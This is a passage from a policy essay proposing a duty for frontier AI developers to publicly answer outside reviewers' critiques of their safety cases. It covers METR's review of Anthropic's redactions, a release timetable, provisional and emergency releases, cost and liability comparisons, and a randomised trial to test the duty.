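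METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report. It thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. But it found that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside, and that its stated reason for redacting another was incomplete. This kind of review is a useful check on a developer that might otherwise label anything embarrassing as secret.

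The public has to trust the reviewer, so the developer should not choose the reviewer on its own. A panel could assign one from an accredited list and ask a second reviewer to repeat a random fifth of the checks. If the reviewer can't say publicly why an answer is adequate, the reviewer should at least state that outsiders can't check whether it is.

### A timetable

The hardest part of a strong duty is fitting it between releases. This timetable is one possibility:

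| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes its draft safety case and gives accredited reviewers the confidential version |
| 21 | Critiques are due |
| 24 | The panel groups similar objections and chooses up to ten that need an answer before release |
| 38 | The developer's answers are due |
| 45 | The panel rules, and the developer can release the model if every answer is adequate |
| 59 | The developer resubmits any answer that the panel sent back |
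| 64 | The panel rules again |

Three weeks is a tight deadline for critics. METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report after 14 days, but took 39 days to send one on the section on automated research. The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly 78 working days. Working full time, the same team would need at least 13 working days, and more if some tasks had to wait for others.

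The two weeks would give the developer time to rerun a short test but not to design a difficult one. If a difficult test is needed, the developer could name the test and a date for it, and use a safeguard until then.

Frontier releases come at short intervals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's model evaluations with their dates. The 2025 reports on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are 48, 113 and 104 days apart. METR does not evaluate every model, so the gaps between releases can be shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If OpenAI also released a version for each number in between, it released a new version every six or seven weeks.

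A 45-day procedure would therefore take up nearly the whole interval, and one rejected answer would extend it past the next release date. Releases would not necessarily become less frequent, because reviewers could start on one model while the panel finished another, but each model would come out later. If the developer published its draft four weeks before the model would otherwise have been ready for release, the delay would be 17 days, or 36 with a rejected answer.

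Safety documents also age quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of 15 July, and thezvi thought even this gap of about a month now seemed like "quite a while". A panel ruling on day 45 would need to know what had changed since day 0.

### Model families, provisional release and emergencies

A developer that releases a model every six weeks can't repeat the full procedure each time. Anthropic suggests that a single analysis could cover a broad category of models. Similarly, the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and for some additional training. The developer has to write a new case once it has used up that margin.

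Answers could work the same way if each came with a test of whether it can be reused. Suppose the developer tells the biologist that search makes no difference because the model uses it badly. The developer could reuse that answer for later models as long as switching search on raises the score by less than five percentage points. It would run that test on each new model and publish the result. Critics would need to respond only to what had changed, and the panel could finish in days.

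A provisional release would let customers use a model while the developer finishes its answers. The panel could allow it if the developer switched off the disputed feature or limited access to a small group of users. This would work for the biologist's objection, because the assistant can run without search. It wouldn't work for a model like gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI can't take back copies people have already downloaded. Provisional releases should end automatically after, say, 60 days, so that a developer can't leave a difficult objection unanswered indefinitely.

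Some models can do harm before any customer sees them. Google DeepMind's safety case covered use inside the company, though Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant one team or all of Google. A duty triggered only by public release would miss internal use. Anthropic's policy offers a possible trigger. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Accredited reviewers could critique that analysis confidentially while the model stayed secret.

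A developer should never have to wait for permission to withdraw a model, restrict it or fix a security hole. In an emergency, such as a dangerous flaw in the current model that the developer can't patch, it may also need to release a new model quickly. A rival's launch should not count as an emergency. The panel's chair could approve an emergency release within a day and require full answers within 30 days.

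### Other uses of the same effort

Answering critiques takes time from people who could be doing other safety work. Suppose a developer spends 50 hours on each of eight answers, and three panel members each spend eight hours on every answer. The total is 592 hours, slightly less than the 624 hours in 78 working days. A regulator could therefore get another outside review as large as the one by Barrett and colleagues for about the same number of hours.

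Which would repair more flaws depends on how the developer behaves when nobody forces it to answer. Suppose a safety case has 20 flaws, the first review finds eight, and the developer voluntarily fixes a share f of them. A strong duty makes it fix three-quarters of the rest, which is

0.75 × 8 × (1 − f) = 6(1 − f)

A second reviewer who is just as good finds 40% of the 12 flaws that the first one missed, or 4.8 on average, and the developer fixes the same share of those:

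4.8 × f

The strong duty repairs more than a second reviewer when f is below about 56%. A light duty that leads the developer to fix only a quarter of the rest repairs more than a second reviewer only when f is below about 29%.

After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped eight of its 23 objections, or 35%. At that rate, the strong duty would lead to 3.9 more repaired flaws, the second reviewer to 1.7 and the light duty to 1.3. But Anthropic had only six days and might have resolved more objections with more time. The light duty would cost less because it would need no panel.

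Giving critics more access might help more than either. Barrett and colleagues had to work out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause harm, and did not know whether the safety case covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. With better information they could have spent that time testing the argument. An outside body with enough access can also write its own assessment instead of criticising the company's, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

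A regulator could also run the disputed test itself. This would answer the biologist's objection better than any written reply, because a regulator with access to the assistant could turn on search and publish the score. The regulator would need skilled staff and computing power, and it couldn't test an argument about future models or about whether a threshold is strict enough.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses compliance audits, which can show that a developer broke a promise but not that it chose a bad threshold. Auditors with deeper access could check whether the facts in an answer are true. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now auditors will have to take some of what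 a developer tells them on trust.

Liability puts money at risk without requiring a panel to read every argument. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours compulsory insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation can reduce responsible developers' exposure to lawsuits. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer could pay. An insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage would be $10 billion or $1 trillion.

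Liability would also affect what developers write. If a developer publicly rejects a specific warning and the predicted accident then happens, victims can use its answer in court. That gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw, but also a reason to have lawyers remove anything definite from the answer. A law could discourage such vagueness by giving some legal protection to developers that reject an objection with evidence and none to those that answer vaguely.

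### A randomised trial

A trial could measure several of the effects that these calculations only assume. Reviewers would write objections to real safety documents, and the organisers would randomly assign each objection to one of three groups:

- **Public answer.** The developer must publish an answer.
- **Private answer.** The developer must send an answer to the reviewer and the organisers only.
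- **No required answer.** The developer receives the objection and can do what it likes.

Comparing the first two groups would show what publication adds. The third would show how much developers fix anyway. Organisers should balance the groups by how serious the objections are and by how many could be met by rewording alone, since those are much easier to resolve. They should also keep related objections in the same group, because fixing one may fix the others. If a reviewer finds a critical flaw, the developer should have to deal with it outside the trial.

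Experts who don't know the assignments would then rate each disputed step before and after revision. They would see the versions in random order, without dates or answers. An editor could reduce both versions to plain lists of claims and evidence so that polish doesn't affect the ratings. An objection would count as resolved only if the evidence now supported the step and the developer had not simply weakened its main claim.

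*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a starting point for the ratings. It scores companies' frameworks on weighted criteria and gives reasons and quotations for the scores. One framework scored 10% on consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. The trial should also give written reasons, but it should report each quality separately, because in a single weighted total, points for clearer wording could hide the lack of a necessary test.

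The trial would need a lot of documents. Suppose developers fix 30% of flaws when they don't have to answer and 45% when they must answer publicly. The organisers would need about 160 unrelated objections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Because some objections are related, they might need 210 per group, or 630 across the three groups, which is about 32 documents with 20 objections each. If four developers each published three documents a year, the trial would last more than two and a half years. After one year, the organisers could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a rise from 30% to 55%.

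Developers might also neglect the objections they didn't have to answer, which would make the duty look more effective than it is. The organisers could check for this by exempting some whole documents. They could give others a second outside review of equal cost, to test the comparison made above. Both additions would make the trial longer. The first developers to join would probably be volunteers, so the results might not apply to companies that resent the duty.

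Practice safety cases could show whether developers distinguish good objections from bad ones. The organisers would write these for an older model and plant flaws in them, which would be reckless in a document that somebody might rely on. They would also add some convincing but mistaken objections to the reviewers' real ones. The planted flaws would also help estimate the number of accidental ones. If reviewers found six of ten planted flaws and 18 accidental ones, there would probably be about 30 accidental flaws in total, assuming both kinds were equally easy to find. No release would depend on the developers' answers, so the exercise would test their judgement but not their defensiveness.

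Finally, the organisers would check whether developers ran the tests they had promised, on time and with the agreed pass mark, and whether they acted on the results. *Reasons as experiments* (2012) similarly argues that US courts should spend more effort monitoring how agencies behave over time and encourage them to learn by doing. Checks should use the published document. When METR (2026) released its review of Anthropic's section on automated research, it was still waiting for the company to update the public version.

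The organisers should announce before the trial which results would count against the duty. These would be reasonable choices:

- Experts find no more repairs when developers must answer than when they need not, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than ten percentage points.
- Private answers lead to as many repairs as public ones. This would count against publication but not against having to answer.
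- Developers give in to mistaken objections about as often as they accept sound ones.
- Developers miss most of their test dates, or run the tests and ignore the results.
- Documents under the duty contain fewer checkable claims in later editions, compared with the exempt documents.
- A second outside review of equal cost leads to more repairs.
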